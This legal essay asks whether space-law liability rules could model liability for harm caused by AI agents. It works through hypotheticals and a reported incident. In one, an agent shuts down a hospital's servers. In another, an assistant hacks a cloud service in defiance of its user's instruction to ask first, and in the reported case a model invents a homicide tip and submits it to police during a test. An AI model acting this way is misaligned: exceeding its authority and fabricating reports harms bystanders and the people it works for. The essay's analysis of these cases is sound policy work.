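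The family might have had an easier case if the debris had belonged to a private company. American courts may hold companies strictly liable, which means liable without proof of fault, for unusually dangerous activities, and some lawyers think spaceflight qualifies. Britain and Denmark make private operators strictly liable by statute for injuries and property damage on the ground.

### Collisions between satellites from the same country

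If two satellites owned by companies from the same country steer into each other, the owners must also rely on that country's own law. Perry finds serious gaps in the relevant US law.

In *Smith v. United States*, a widow sued the American government over her husband's death in Antarctica. The Supreme Court held that the Federal Tort Claims Act did not apply, because the Act excludes claims arising in a "foreign country" and Antarctica counted as one even though it has no government. By the same reasoning, a company whose satellite was hit by a NASA satellite could not sue under the Act.

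Courts can probably hear a case between two private companies about a collision in orbit without claiming sovereignty over space. A court that orders one American company to pay another is exercising power over the companies, which does not involve claiming any part of outer space. Congress has also given federal courts exclusive jurisdiction over outsiders' claims arising from licensed launches and re-entries, without limiting this to damage on Earth. Perry is more cautious and thinks courts might be justified in refusing such a case, because applying national law in orbit could amount to a forbidden claim of sovereignty. An owner who does not want to test the point can insure its own satellite or agree in advance with other operators on how to share losses.

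### People on board

Perry treats harm on board a spacecraft separately from harm the spacecraft causes. If one passenger injures another, the Convention does not apply because no space object caused the damage. If equipment explodes, a space object arguably did cause the damage, but the Convention's exclusions for nationals and participants still apply.

Suppose an AI agent managing the cabin of a spacecraft registered in State A reduces the oxygen supply to save power, and a foreign tourist on board suffers brain damage. Perry suggests that the Convention may cover foreign passengers unless being on board counts as taking part. But Article III protects only people on board another launching State's space object, and this tourist was on the one that caused the harm. The tourist's government would do better to rely on Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty, which has no such restriction.

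The tourist could also sue the operator. State A's courts would normally have jurisdiction because State A is the State of registry. Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty mentions a spacecraft's personnel but not its passengers, which could cause difficulty if one tourist sued another. This claim concerns the spacecraft itself, so State A's jurisdiction is fairly clear. Its courts might still apply another country's law if the accident was more closely connected to that country.

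Astronauts who work for the American government have fewer options. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the widow of its pilot, who was a naval officer, sued the government. The court rejected her claim because he had died in the course of his military service. Civilian employees also cannot sue under the Federal Tort Claims Act for injuries at work, though they can receive compensation through a separate scheme.

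Paying passengers may have given up their claims before take-off. Florida and Virginia protect spaceflight companies from claims by participants who were told of the risks and agreed to them. If State A had a similar law, the operator would point to the form the tourist signed. The tourist could reply that accepting the risk of a rocket explosion did not mean consenting to let an AI agent ration the oxygen.

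## The case for applying the space rules to AI agents on Earth

Most AI agents run on ordinary servers, where the space treaties do not apply, but they can still harm people in other countries. Suppose a developer in one country builds an agent to shut down unused servers, and a retailer in a second country deploys it on rented computers in a third to shut down its own. An old password in the retailer's files still opens a network that now belongs to a hospital in a fourth country. The agent mistakes the hospital's servers for abandoned ones and switches them off.

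The hospital's government would struggle to hold any of the other three States responsible. Under the ordinary attribution test, a State is not responsible for what a private retailer or software company does. The hospital's government could argue instead that one of the three States had failed to stop others from using its territory to cause harm abroad. Rohit Gupta suggests this argument for fully autonomous systems in *Who Let the Bots Out* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), but admits that the State could reply that it had made its best efforts, or that nobody could have foreseen what an opaque model would do. He adds that the law largely defines cross-border harm by its physical consequences, and switching off a server may have none.

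Rules copied from the space treaties would give the hospital's government a claim against a State even if no official had done anything wrong.

### Who has proposed space law as a model

Samuel White, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, makes the closest comparison in the Lieber Institute's *Time to Treat Hackers Like Satellites* (2025). He complains that governments tolerate hackers on their territory and then deny any connection with them. He proposes making States internationally responsible for harmful cyber operations launched from within their borders, whether by officials or private individuals. White writes only about hackers, but an AI agent that enters a hospital's network without permission does much the same thing.

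White expects his rule to remove the need for due diligence, but his test partly brings it back, because he would ask whether the State had authorized the activity, supervised it, or "made real efforts to prevent" it. A State that had tried hard could argue that it owed nothing. Victims fare better under the traditional reading of Article VI, because a State answers for its company's carelessness even if the State supervised the company properly.

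Manifund's *Making AI Labs Accountable*, an undated application for research funding, proposes commercial space law as a model for AI companies. The applicant, a lawyer who advises businesses on the EU's AI Act, wants $28,000 to begin a year-long study of liability rules, compulsory insurance, audit rights and the duties of company boards. The lawyer argues that space companies and AI developers both create risks for people around the world who have no say in the rules, and that both work without clear national jurisdiction.

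This is a research plan, not a finding, and the point about jurisdiction is overstated. A satellite has a State of registry, and an AI developer has staff and computers in identifiable countries. The usual difficulty with an AI agent is that several States each have jurisdiction over part of the chain. The space treaties are a useful model because they deal with that situation.

Other writers value the Outer Space Treaty mainly as proof that rivals can agree. Harding (2020), in *Lessons from history*, points out that governments agreed on it during the Cold War, before anyone had walked on the Moon, by keeping it short. She thinks its drafters never expected private organizations to have the resources for space exploration. But Article VI expressly covers such organizations, so the treaty may be a better model for AI than she suggests. Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation warned in the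 Quartz article *How to regulate AI, according to the 1967 Outer Space Treaty* that fixed rules would go out of date, and that governments would also need a body able to adjust them.

Lee (2024), in *Autonomous Weapons, War Crimes, and Accountability*, wants a treaty modelled on the Outer Space Treaty for weapons that choose their own targets, so that victims have someone to hold to account. He credits international agreements of this kind with stopping countries from developing missile systems in space. That is evidence about arms control, not about whether the liability rules work. The Stimson Center's *Is There A Space Skeleton Key for Unlocking Accountability in Cyberspace?* describes the accountability of States as "a concrete reality in space". States do have these duties, but they have hardly ever been tested by a claim.

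White's article therefore offers a precedent for making States answer for private actors and supervise them. The other comparisons below are this report's own: the different rules for bystanders and participants, the review of model updates, the register of agents on Earth, and joint liability along the AI supply chain.

### A State would answer for its companies

Under a rule copied from Article VI, the retailer's State would be responsible for the retailer's use of the agent as if a government department had deployed it. The hospital's government would not have to show that officials had ordered the shutdown or known about it. The developer's State would likewise be responsible for careless work on the model, and the host State for careless conduct by the company running the data centre.

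The deployer's State should usually bear responsibility first, because the deployer chose the agent's task, gave it passwords, and decided whether a person had to approve a shutdown. The developer may know nothing about these choices.

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a narrower rule. It describes agents that would obey their users except where an instruction would breach a chosen treaty, and argues that the law should treat such an agent's actions as those of the State that deploys it. The article deliberately does not address private deployers. If the hospital's government could rely only on this rule, it would have a claim against a foreign ministry whose agent switched off the servers, but not against the State of a retailer whose agent did the same.

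Hammond (2015), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Problem of State Accountability*, argues that States should be liable for their autonomous weapons because States are best placed to limit violations, although existing law would need to change. A State has less control over a retailer's agent than over its own weapons, but it can still require tests, demand records, and forbid certain uses, which a foreign hospital cannot do.

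Copying Article VI would not be enough, because a State is responsible only if someone breached a duty. If the retailer and the developer had both been careful, the hospital would need a rule that grants compensation without a breach.

### Bystanders and participants

Under the Liability Convention, people harmed on the ground need not prove fault, but the owner of a damaged satellite must. A similar rule for AI agents would not require proof of fault from anyone who had not chosen to deal with the agent that harmed them.

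Two businesses whose purchasing agents negotiate with each other are participants. Suppose one business's agent misreads a quantity and the other business loses money. Both businesses chose to let software bargain for them, could have set spending limits, and have records of the exchange, so it is reasonable to ask the one that lost money to prove that the other was at fault.

The hospital is in a different position. The Convention protects a house because it is on the ground, even if the owner's country has satellites. Similarly, the hospital should count as a bystander because a stranger's agent entered its network, even if the hospital itself uses an AI agent to book appointments.

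Proving fault would be especially hard for bystanders. Tran writes in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) that the opacity of AI systems and the number of companies involved leave claimants at a persistent disadvantage on evidence. The hospital can see which commands arrived, but not the agent's instructions, the model's test results, or the retailer's reasons for letting the agent act alone.

Agents will also cause some harm when no one is at fault. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day, and one task in 100 million seriously harms an outsider. That is about 3.65 accidents a year (1,000,000 × 365 ÷ 100,000,000). Even if the company had tested its agents thoroughly, a rule of absolute liability would make its State pay for these accidents, as it would for debris from a properly tested satellite.

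The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a bill for American states that applies a similar idea to companies. It would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, even if the model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. The bill also denies AI models legal personality, so a developer could not shift responsibility to the model. But one hospital's outage may not count as a catastrophe, and because the bill covers developers, the retailer would fall under other laws. The space rule would also cover smaller losses and let the hospital's government claim compensation from a State.

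### Supervision after deployment

An agent can change long after a regulator approves it. The developer may replace the model, or the retailer may give the agent access to another system. A rule copied from Article VI, requiring "authorization and continuing supervision," would cover both changes.

Each State could supervise the activities within its jurisdiction. The developer's State would check how the developer tests new model versions. The deployer's State would review the agent's task, its access to other systems, and which of its actions need human approval. The host State would make sure the data centre could stop an agent when asked. As with satellites, officials would not have to approve every action.

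Reviewing every update would be impractical. If the developer issues a new version every two months and the retailer runs 40 different agents, that makes 240 checks a year. The regulator could concentrate on the few agents that can shut down systems or move large sums of money. For those, the retailer would repeat a fixed set of tests before switching to a new version, and the developer would keep the old version available in the meantime. A test with somebody else's unlabelled servers might have exposed the mistake that closed the hospital.

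Jesús Bernal Allende, a consultant who has written a book on law for autonomous systems in space, proposes something similar for spacecraft. In an interview with Constellations, he called for certification to become "a dynamic state rather than a one-time authorization". People would grant a system authority in advance, within explicit limits. If it acted outside them, its operator could be liable even if the action turned out well. Applied to the retailer, this would mean certifying the agent to shut down only a listed set of the retailer's own servers. A command to any other server would exceed its authority, and nobody would have to work out why the model sent it.

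States may already have some duty to regulate AI. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that the right to life and the precautionary principle require States to act against the risk of human extinction from AI. Under the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty does not justify delay when the possible harm is grave. They acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact limits. Their argument supports a duty to act before any harm occurs, but a duty limited to extinction risk would not oblige a State to license a retailer's AI agent.

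The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights is closer to the hospital's case. According to Gupta, it requires its parties to take measures covering activities throughout an AI system's life cycle, with exceptions for national defence and security. Continuing supervision would make this duty more specific, because regulators would have to keep checking a system after its release.

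### A register of agents

None of these rules helps a hospital that cannot find out whose agent entered its network. White complains that attribution in cyberspace is still opaque, and contrasts this with the information States must provide about space objects. He does not describe what a similar register for cyberspace would contain. For AI agents, it could follow the Registration Convention fairly closely:

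| What the State of registry reports about a space object | Counterpart for an AI agent |
|---|---|
| The launching States | The States of the deployer, the developer and the host |
| An identifying number | A number that the agent gives whenever it connects to someone else's system |
| Date and place of launch | Date of deployment and the data centre where the agent runs |
| Basic orbit | The systems and accounts it has permission to use |
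| General function | Its task |
| No counterpart | The model's current version, and a person who can stop the agent at any hour |

The deployer's State would keep the entry, since the deployer knows most of these facts. A company may start a thousand copies of an agent in an hour, so registering each deployment would be simpler than registering each copy. The agent should also sign its messages cryptographically. Otherwise, another agent could copy its number, and the hospital would blame the wrong country.

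Wang suggests that the existing Registration Convention may help people trace AI systems in orbit. Bernal Allende wants a fuller register that shows what an autonomous system may decide and when a human can override it, so that other operators could check before dealing with it. He would also make registration a condition of operating legally and hold anyone who fails to register fully liable. On Earth, hospitals and banks could configure their networks to refuse agents without a valid registration. This would give ordinary companies a practical reason to register, although criminals would look for ways around the check.

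### One claim against several States

An AI agent often depends on companies in several countries. Tran describes a Southeast Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on an open model from an American company. If the chatbot gives false health information, the firm's liability may be fairly clear, but the American company's remains unsettled.

A rule copied from Article V of the Liability Convention would let a victim's government claim the full loss from any liable State, and the liable States would then settle their shares among themselves. This would also fix an ambiguity in White's proposal. The retailer's staff instructed the agent in one country, but the commands came from computers in another. If only the State from which an operation was "launched" were liable, each State could argue that the operation was launched from the other. Under joint liability, the hospital's government could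 claim from either.

The definition of a launching State provides an initial list of the States that would be liable for harm caused by an AI agent. The deployer's State corresponds to the State that launches an object or procures its launch, and the host State corresponds to the State whose territory or facility the launcher uses. The developer's State has no counterpart in the definition.

The case for including the developer's State is stronger for AI agents than for satellites, because the model determines nearly all of an agent's choices, while a satellite's software is one component among many. The test suggested earlier for satellites, whether the developer knowingly keeps the power to change or direct the system, would work here too. It would make the developer's State liable if the developer runs the model as a service, but not if the developer publishes the model for anyone to download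 and keeps no control over it.

Tran identifies several ideas from other fields that might carry over to AI, including strict liability and shared compensation funds, but does not propose a particular institution. Tran points out that insurance can compensate victims without anyone first deciding who in the supply chain was at fault, and the same is true of joint liability.

### What the hospital could recover

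Suppose the servers stay off for two days. The hospital spends $2 million restoring its systems and loses $3 million in income from cancelled treatment. One patient suffers a permanent injury, valued at $1 million, because surgeons have to delay an operation. The developer had installed an update on the retailer's copy of the agent a week earlier.

The hospital's government would have to prove three things:

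- the losses and the injury;
- that the agent's commands caused them, using the hospital's access logs, the agent's registered number and the patient's medical records;
- that the State it claims from is on the list of liable States, using the register.

It would not have to explain why the agent mistook the servers for abandoned ones, or show that any company or official was careless.

The patient's injury fits the Liability Convention's definition of damage. The $2 million is less certain, because no machine was physically damaged. The hospital's government could argue that an unusable server is damaged property, much as Canada did about its contaminated land. The lost income would raise the same doubts as indirect losses do under the Convention. If the drafters wanted hospitals to recover the full $6 million, they would have to define damage to include the loss of data, the loss of use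 of computer systems and the income that depends on them.

The hospital's government could then collect $6 million from the retailer's State. How the States divide the bill afterwards depends on whether the rules include the developer's State and on what investigators find. Suppose they put 60% of the fault on the retailer, which left the old password in place and let the agent act without approval, and 40% on the developer, which skipped a test before the update. They find no fault in the data centre. The Liability Convention's rule for harm to third States, which divides compensation by fault or equally if nobody can establish fault, would give these results:

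| Rule | Retailer's State | Developer's State | Host State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct copy of the space rules, without the developer's State | $6m | $0 | $0 |
| Developer's State included | $3.6m | $2.4m | $0 |
| Developer's State included, but nobody can establish fault | $2m | $2m | $2m |

The hospital receives the same amount in every row. Under the direct copy, the retailer's State would have to pay for the developer's mistake, and could recover the money only through its own recourse law or the retailer's contract with the developer. Including the developer's State would give that State a reason to insist on testing. The last row is hard on the host State, which could ask the other two to cover its share before it agreed to host such agents.

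Suppose the retailer had never registered the agent. The hospital's logs would contain only the address of a rented computer. The hospital's government could claim from the host State, which has the legal power to make the data centre name its customer. The host State would have good reason to identify the customer quickly, because it would otherwise bear the loss alone.

The required proof would change if the hospital also had an agent managing its servers. Suppose the retailer's agent asked whether the machines were still in use, and the hospital's agent wrongly answered no. Because both organizations had let software deal with the other side, the fault rule would apply to the hospital's $5 million loss. The hospital's government would need the retailer's test results and decision logs to prove fault, and the retailer's State could blame the hospital's agent for the wrong answer.

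The patient had not deployed anything and should still be able to recover damages without proving fault. The drafters would have to say this explicitly, because the Convention's fault rule also covers people on board a damaged spacecraft, and a court might treat hospital patients like passengers.

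## The case against, and the other rules available on Earth

The hospital would recover its $6 million only if its government chose to ask for it. This is one of several objections to copying the space rules for AI agents. Most have a reasonable answer, but it often requires changing the rules. Courts and legislatures on Earth also have other approaches.

### When a government will not claim

Under the Liability Convention, a victim gets nothing unless some State brings the claim. A government may not want to quarrel with an ally, or may worry that its own companies' agents will cause the next accident. It may also find the sums too small. Suppose a faulty shopping agent overcharges 200,000 people in 40 countries by $50 each. Together they lose $10 million, but the average country has 5,000 victims with total losses of $250,000, and few foreign ministries would spend a year negotiating over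 that amount.

The Convention's alternatives, such as suing in the liable State's courts, are not much use to someone who has lost $50. A treaty on AI agents could instead let people file directly with a claims office, and the liable State would still pay. Diplomats would then handle only large or disputed cases.

The Convention's awards are also binding only if both sides agree. A new treaty could require States to accept awards in advance, though a State might still refuse to pay. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* points out that international law has no central enforcement body. An injured State can go to an international court, impose sanctions or turn to the UN Security Council, which is often deadlocked. But a hospital that sued the retailer would also have to enforce its judgment, perhaps in another country, and a small retailer might go bankrupt before paying.

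States have made only one recorded claim in more than fifty years, over Cosmos 954. Defenders of the Convention can fairly reply that space objects have done little damage abroad, but this also means nobody knows whether the procedure could handle many claims in a year. If AI agents caused 100 serious cross-border accidents a year and each claim took the full three and a half years, about 350 claims would be open at any time, each possibly with its own commission. Most would probably settle earlier, but a permanent tribunal would still make more sense.

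### Losses outside the definition of damage

The overcharged shoppers face another problem, because purely financial loss does not fit the Convention's definition of damage. Drafters could widen the definition, as they would have to for the hospital. But unlimited compensation is easier to accept for a falling fuel tank, which can destroy only what it hits, than for a software failure, whose effects can spread much further. If the hospital could claim its lost income, drafters would also have to decide whether a laboratory could claim for the tests the hospital stopped ordering.

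Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gathered more than 20 members of the country's legal community to discuss such questions. Some worried that broad liability without fault would deter companies from using agents at all, according to IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026). The group considered several ways to limit liability, including capping the amount, applying strict liability only to high-risk uses or to services sold to consumers, and limiting liability by the number of "hops" between the agent and the loss.

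A one-hop limit would presumably cover the hospital, whose servers the agent switched off, but not the patient whose operation the surgeons then delayed. That would exclude the person who suffered most. A better rule would limit only claims for financial losses and compensate injuries however many hops away they are.

The Convention also excludes claims by a launching State's own nationals. For AI agents, this could leave out a large share of victims, since many companies do most of their business at home. If the hospital were in the same country as the retailer, it would have no claim against that country under the copied rules. The usual answer is that each country can deal with domestic accidents under its own law, but that works only if the country does so. Otherwise a foreign hospital would be better off than a local one. The Otero family made a similar complaint after debris hit their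 house in Florida. A treaty could require each State to give its own residents the same right to compensation.

### Launches are rare and agents are not

A rocket launch takes months to prepare and other governments can see it, whereas anyone with a computer can start an AI agent and easily make a thousand more. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) doubts that monitoring and enforcement will work well on agents that act at superhuman speed and scale and make decisions nobody can interpret.

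Defenders of the space model could say that an agent's action is more like a satellite's manoeuvre than a launch. American officials license SpaceX without approving each manoeuvre by its satellites, and a regulator could similarly license a retailer that uses thousands of agents.

This works for businesses that a State can find and penalise, but not for a fraudster who downloads an open model and runs it at home. Under rules copied from the Convention, the fraudster's State would have to pay for the harm even though it had little chance of finding the fraudster beforehand. That burden is easier to accept for launches, because hardly anyone can launch a rocket in secret. A treaty could therefore begin with commercial agents that have access to important systems, although this would leave some victims of crime without a claim.

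#### Does the company still have a reason to be careful?

If the State pays, the company may take less care. Suppose a $1 million test would cut the chance of a $50 million accident from 10% to 5%. The test is worth doing because it prevents an average of $2.5 million in damage. But if the company would have to repay its government at most $10 million, the test saves the company an average of only $500,000, so the company has a financial reason to skip it.

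The government bears the other $40 million and would save $2 million on average if the company ran the test, so it has good reason to make the test a condition of the company's licence. To do so, it needs officials who know which tests to require. A higher limit on repayment would help where officials lack that knowledge, provided the company could pay or was insured.

Members of the Singapore group raised a related objection, that strict liability in general treats a company that invested in testing the same as one that did not, and may encourage users to be careless. Others replied that a company that releases an agent knows the agent is unpredictable, and should not escape liability just because it took care.

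### A false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. During an automated test, the model had to think up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and perform them, and one of the pages had a police tip form.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, but the page contained no description of the killer.

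The website's records marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. The police called the delay unacceptable and said technology companies must prevent their systems from giving false information to law enforcement.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. The company suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

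#### Why the Liability Convention's rules would not help

Anthropic and the Philadelphia police are both American, so under rules copied from the Convention, the United States would be both the State making the claim and the State that had to pay. There would also be almost nothing to claim for, since the tip injured nobody and damaged no property. Adding lost data and lost use of computers to the definition of damage would not change this, because the website kept working. The police could perhaps claim for the hours their staff spent looking for the tip in October.

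A rule copied from Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty would fit this incident better, since a State can breach its duty of supervision even if no damage occurs. But States owe that duty to one another, and no other State had a stake in a form on a Philadelphia website, so the United States would have to put similar duties into its own law. A regulator could then require a company to specify which forms a model may submit during a test on the live internet, and to report a mistake within days. Such rules would have been more useful here than a right to compensation.

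#### If the tip had gone abroad

Suppose the model had sent its tip to the police in a Canadian city and included the address of a man who had nothing to do with the murder. Officers raid his home and injure him, and his medical costs and other losses come to $400,000. Under the copied rules, Canada could claim against the United States. Canada would not have to show that Anthropic's instructions were careless, and it would not matter that nobody had foreseen the tip.

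The United States could still argue that the officers' decision caused the injury. Canada's best answer would be that police are supposed to act on tips, so a raid is a fairly direct result of a convincing false tip. If the officers relied on a single anonymous message without checking anything, the United States could also try to reduce what it owes by showing that Canada was grossly negligent. The injured man might then receive less because of mistakes by the police who injured him, and would have to seek the rest from them. Drafters should avoid this by letting the two States divide the cost between themselves after he has been paid in full.

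Canada's claim depends on the harm being both physical and foreign. If the Canadian police had only wasted a week on the tip, the loss would fall outside the Convention's definition of damage. If the raid had taken place in Philadelphia, the man would have to rely on American law.

### Other rules for harm by AI agents

Most people harmed by an AI agent will look first to national law, which usually makes a person or company pay instead of a State. Some of the rules in the table below already apply, while others would need new legislation to cover AI agents.

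| Rule | Who pays | What the claimant must prove | Which harms count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space rules, adapted for AI agents | The States of the deployer and the host, and perhaps the developer's State | Damage and causation; also fault if the claimant's own agent was dealing with the other side | Injury and property damage, plus lost data and income if the drafters include them |
| Negligence, as in England and Singapore | Whoever was careless | A duty of care, carelessness, causation and foreseeable harm | Mainly injury and property damage; courts restrict claims for purely financial loss |
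| EU product liability | The manufacturer, which can be a software developer | A defect, damage and causation | Injury to people, and damage to private property or data |
| Agency law, applied by analogy | The person or company for whom the agent acted | That the act was within the agent's authority or role | Depends on the type of claim |
| States' duty of due diligence | The State that failed to take reasonable care | That failure, causation and usually foreseeable harm | Harm to other States and to people and companies there |
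| Nuclear liability | The plant's operator up to a limit; the State may pay above it | Damage and causation | Damage from a nuclear accident |

Under national rules, a victim of cross-border harm must first work out which country's courts and law apply, a problem the space rules avoid. Tran gives the example of an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. He did not sue, but the case raised questions about jurisdiction even with only one victim and one company. The hospital would have to answer the same questions for a retailer, a developer and a data centre in three different countries.

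### Negligence in England and Singapore

Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a statement on 7 July 2026 on how English private law applies to harm that nobody caused deliberately. The taskforce is an industry-led group that promotes the use of English law for new technology. The statement does not bind courts, but leading barristers wrote it, and judges have cited the taskforce's earlier statements.

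The taskforce concluded that English law largely does not need special rules for AI. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* sets out the taskforce's main points. If no contract covers the loss, the victim's main claim is in negligence. Someone who uses AI carelessly is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and so is the developer of an application with a narrow purpose. The developer of a general-purpose model is usually not liable if somebody else used the model in an unforeseeable way or did not test it enough.

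An employer can be liable for an employee who misuses AI even if the employer did nothing wrong. But AI is not a legal person, so nobody can be liable in this way for the AI's own mistakes. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that liability without fault generally arises only under Britain's product liability law, which covers AI built into a physical product but usually not software alone. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing that limit.

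If English law applied to the hospital's case, a court could well find the retailer careless over the old password and the lack of human approval. The developer also risks liability because it built the agent for one narrow purpose. The developer had also installed an untested update a week earlier, and according to A&O Shearman, the taskforce thought that software updates could support a duty of care by an application's developer. This resembles the test suggested earlier for the developer's State, which depends on whether the developer can still change the system.

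The hospital might still recover much less than under the space rules. English courts seldom award damages for purely financial loss in negligence, so the $3 million in lost income would be in doubt, and the $2 million for restoring undamaged machines might be too. The patient has a recognized kind of injury, but would have to show that the retailer should have foreseen harm to someone in a hospital when it thought it was shutting down its own servers.

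The taskforce expects courts to manage the problem of proving causation. For example, they may ask whether a company's carelessness "materially contributed" to the harm, without requiring proof that the harm would not otherwise have happened. This could help the patient if investigators could not separate the retailer's mistake from the developer's. However, the taskforce exists to promote English law, and its expectation is largely untested because few cases about AI have reached the courts.

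#### When everyone was careful

The Singapore group also thought that existing law could deal with many cases, but it looked more closely at accidents for which nobody seems to be at fault. In its main example, Alice asks an AI assistant to book a popular class that opens for booking at midnight. The assistant needs her card details, but the cloud service that stores them is down for maintenance. Alice has told it to ask her before doing anything important. It reasons that she is asleep and the class will soon be full, so it hacks into the service without asking her. The hack disrupts the service further and exposes other customers' personal data, and some of them become victims of identity theft.

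Each claimant would have trouble proving negligence. The company that sold the assistant had no relationship with the other customers, and a court might hesitate to say that the company owed a duty of care to everyone. Its terms of use made Alice responsible for whatever the assistant did. Those terms do not bind the other customers, but they might affect whether the company owed them a duty. Alice had given a sensible instruction, and it would be hard to expect an ordinary user to watch the assistant all night. Hacking seems an extreme step for a program that makes bookings, so a court might call the losses unforeseeable.

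Some members answered this last point with the usual rule that only the type of harm has to be foreseeable. A company that uses a trading agent may not foresee that it will steal from other people's accounts, but it can foresee that the agent might cause financial losses. Others went further and argued that everyone knows agents behave unpredictably, so a company that uses one accepts the risk. That argument comes close to strict liability, because it would make almost any accident count as foreseeable.

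In *Rylands v Fletcher*, a nineteenth-century case about a reservoir that burst into a neighbouring mine, the English courts made the landowner pay although he had not been negligent. The Singapore group disagreed about whether AI agents are dangerous enough for a similar rule. Solicitors Journal reports a comparison with animals. The keeper of a wild animal may be liable without fault, while a pet's owner is usually liable only if they were careless or knew it was dangerous. An agent that sorts emails would then be treated like a pet, and one that can shut down other people's computers more like a wild animal. The law would need a way to tell them apart, and could reasonably start with a list of the systems each agent can reach.

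The group also discussed making several companies liable together, with one of them paying the victim first and recovering shares from the rest. This is close to the rule for joint launches, except that companies would pay and the victim's government would not need to be involved. Alice's cloud provider would not need to find out whether the model or the assistant built on it had caused the hack. But the group thought it would be hard to choose which company should pay first.

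### The EU's rule for defective software

The EU has gone further than Britain by treating software as a product. Its new Product Liability Directive came into force in December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into their own law. It covers AI systems whether they are built into a machine or supplied separately, but only those placed on the EU market or put into service after that date, so an older agent would remain under the previous rules.

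The manufacturer is liable for damage caused by its defective product even if it was not at fault. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer or authorized representative can also be liable, so the victim doesn't have to sue abroad. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. These rules reduce the problem of proof that makes negligence claims so difficult.

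The Directive protects only individuals, and only for injury, the loss of private data, and damage to property not used exclusively for work. In the hospital's case, it would help the patient but not the hospital. The patient would have to show that the agent was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. The skipped test would support this. The developer could reply that the agent did what it was built to do, and that the real mistake was the retailer's old password. The Directive would not make the retailer pay for that mistake, because the retailer did not make the agent.

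The EU had planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make fault easier to prove, but Tran notes that it was never adopted. Claims against a careless company that merely uses an AI agent therefore still depend mostly on each member state's law. For the patient, the Product Liability Directive resembles the space rule for bystanders, except that a company pays and no government has to take up the case.

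### Treating the software like an employee

Agency law has long governed people who act on behalf of others. Under it, a shop assistant can bind the shop to a sale, and an employer often has to pay for an employee's mistakes. Kolt uses agency law and economists' work on delegation to identify what can go wrong when someone hands a task to an AI agent. He gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. That instruction leaves open which websites the agent may use, when it must ask the user before going ahead, and whether it may pass some of the work to other agents.

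These questions are useful because they focus on what the agent had authority to do. The retailer authorized its agent to shut down only the retailer's own servers. If the law treated the agent like an independent contractor who had gone beyond the job, the retailer might owe nothing. If the law treated it like an employee, the retailer would probably have to pay, since employers are often liable for employees who do their job badly or disobey an instruction while doing it. The employee comparison is better for the hospital, and it is also fairer because the retailer chose the task and received the benefit.

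Agency law applies to AI agents only by analogy, because in law an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, and software cannot agree to anything. The Singapore group discussed agency law only briefly before turning to contracts and negligence, and the UK taskforce rejected vicarious liability for the acts of an AI system. A legislature would probably have to create the rule. Kolt himself thinks AI agents will need new legal and technical infrastructure, because the usual ways of controlling a human agent, such as the threat of losing a bonus or a job, may not work on them.

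Contracts between two AI agents raise a different difficulty. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 Singapore case, trading programs exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate because of a technical failure. The losing side wanted to cancel the trades. The majority looked at what the other side's programmer knew when he wrote the program, found that he had not known of any mistake, and let the trades stand. One judge would have asked instead whether a reasonable trader could have seen the price as anything other than an error.

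The majority's test works for programs that follow fixed rules, but it would be hard to apply to the two purchasing agents discussed earlier, because no programmer decided what either would offer. The dissenting judge's test suits them better, but it might leave businesses less sure that their agents' deals would be upheld.

### What States already owe one another

A State may already have a duty of due diligence over the AI agents that companies develop or use on its territory. This duty covers harm to other States and to people and companies in them, whether an agent malfunctions or someone misuses it, according to an article in Just Security that draws on work by the Partnership on AI. In the example of the false tip, Canada could therefore make a claim without waiting for a new treaty.

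Under the adapted space rules, Canada would need to prove only the injury and its cause, while under due diligence it would also have to show that the United States had failed to take care. The United States could answer, as a State accused over the hospital could, that it had made its best efforts or that nobody could have foreseen what the model would do.

That second defence weakens with each reported incident. Fortune reports that Anthropic briefed the White House on the cases involving American government agencies. If a model caused similar trouble in Canada next year, American officials would find it hard to say they did not know this could happen.

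Just Security also recommends measures including tests before and after release, limits on what agents can access, human oversight of high-stakes decisions and remedies for victims. A tribunal could use a list like this to judge whether a State had been careful, much as it might use the debris guidelines for satellites. The duty is currently too vague for a government to know how many of these measures it needs, and not all lawyers agree that the duty extends to AI agents.

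### The nuclear model

Nuclear liability rules are designed for accidents that are rare and may be enormous. A plant's operator is liable for any damage the plant causes, regardless of fault, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage*. Most countries make operators buy insurance. National laws and international conventions limit how much the operator owes, and the State can take responsibility for losses above that limit. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires operators to have as much liability cover as private insurers are willing to sell, according to American Nuclear Insurers.

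Many nuclear laws also make the operator's liability exclusive. If a faulty valve causes an accident, victims claim compensation from the operator, not from the company that made the valve. Victims do not have to investigate the supply chain, and suppliers do not each have to insure against the same disaster.

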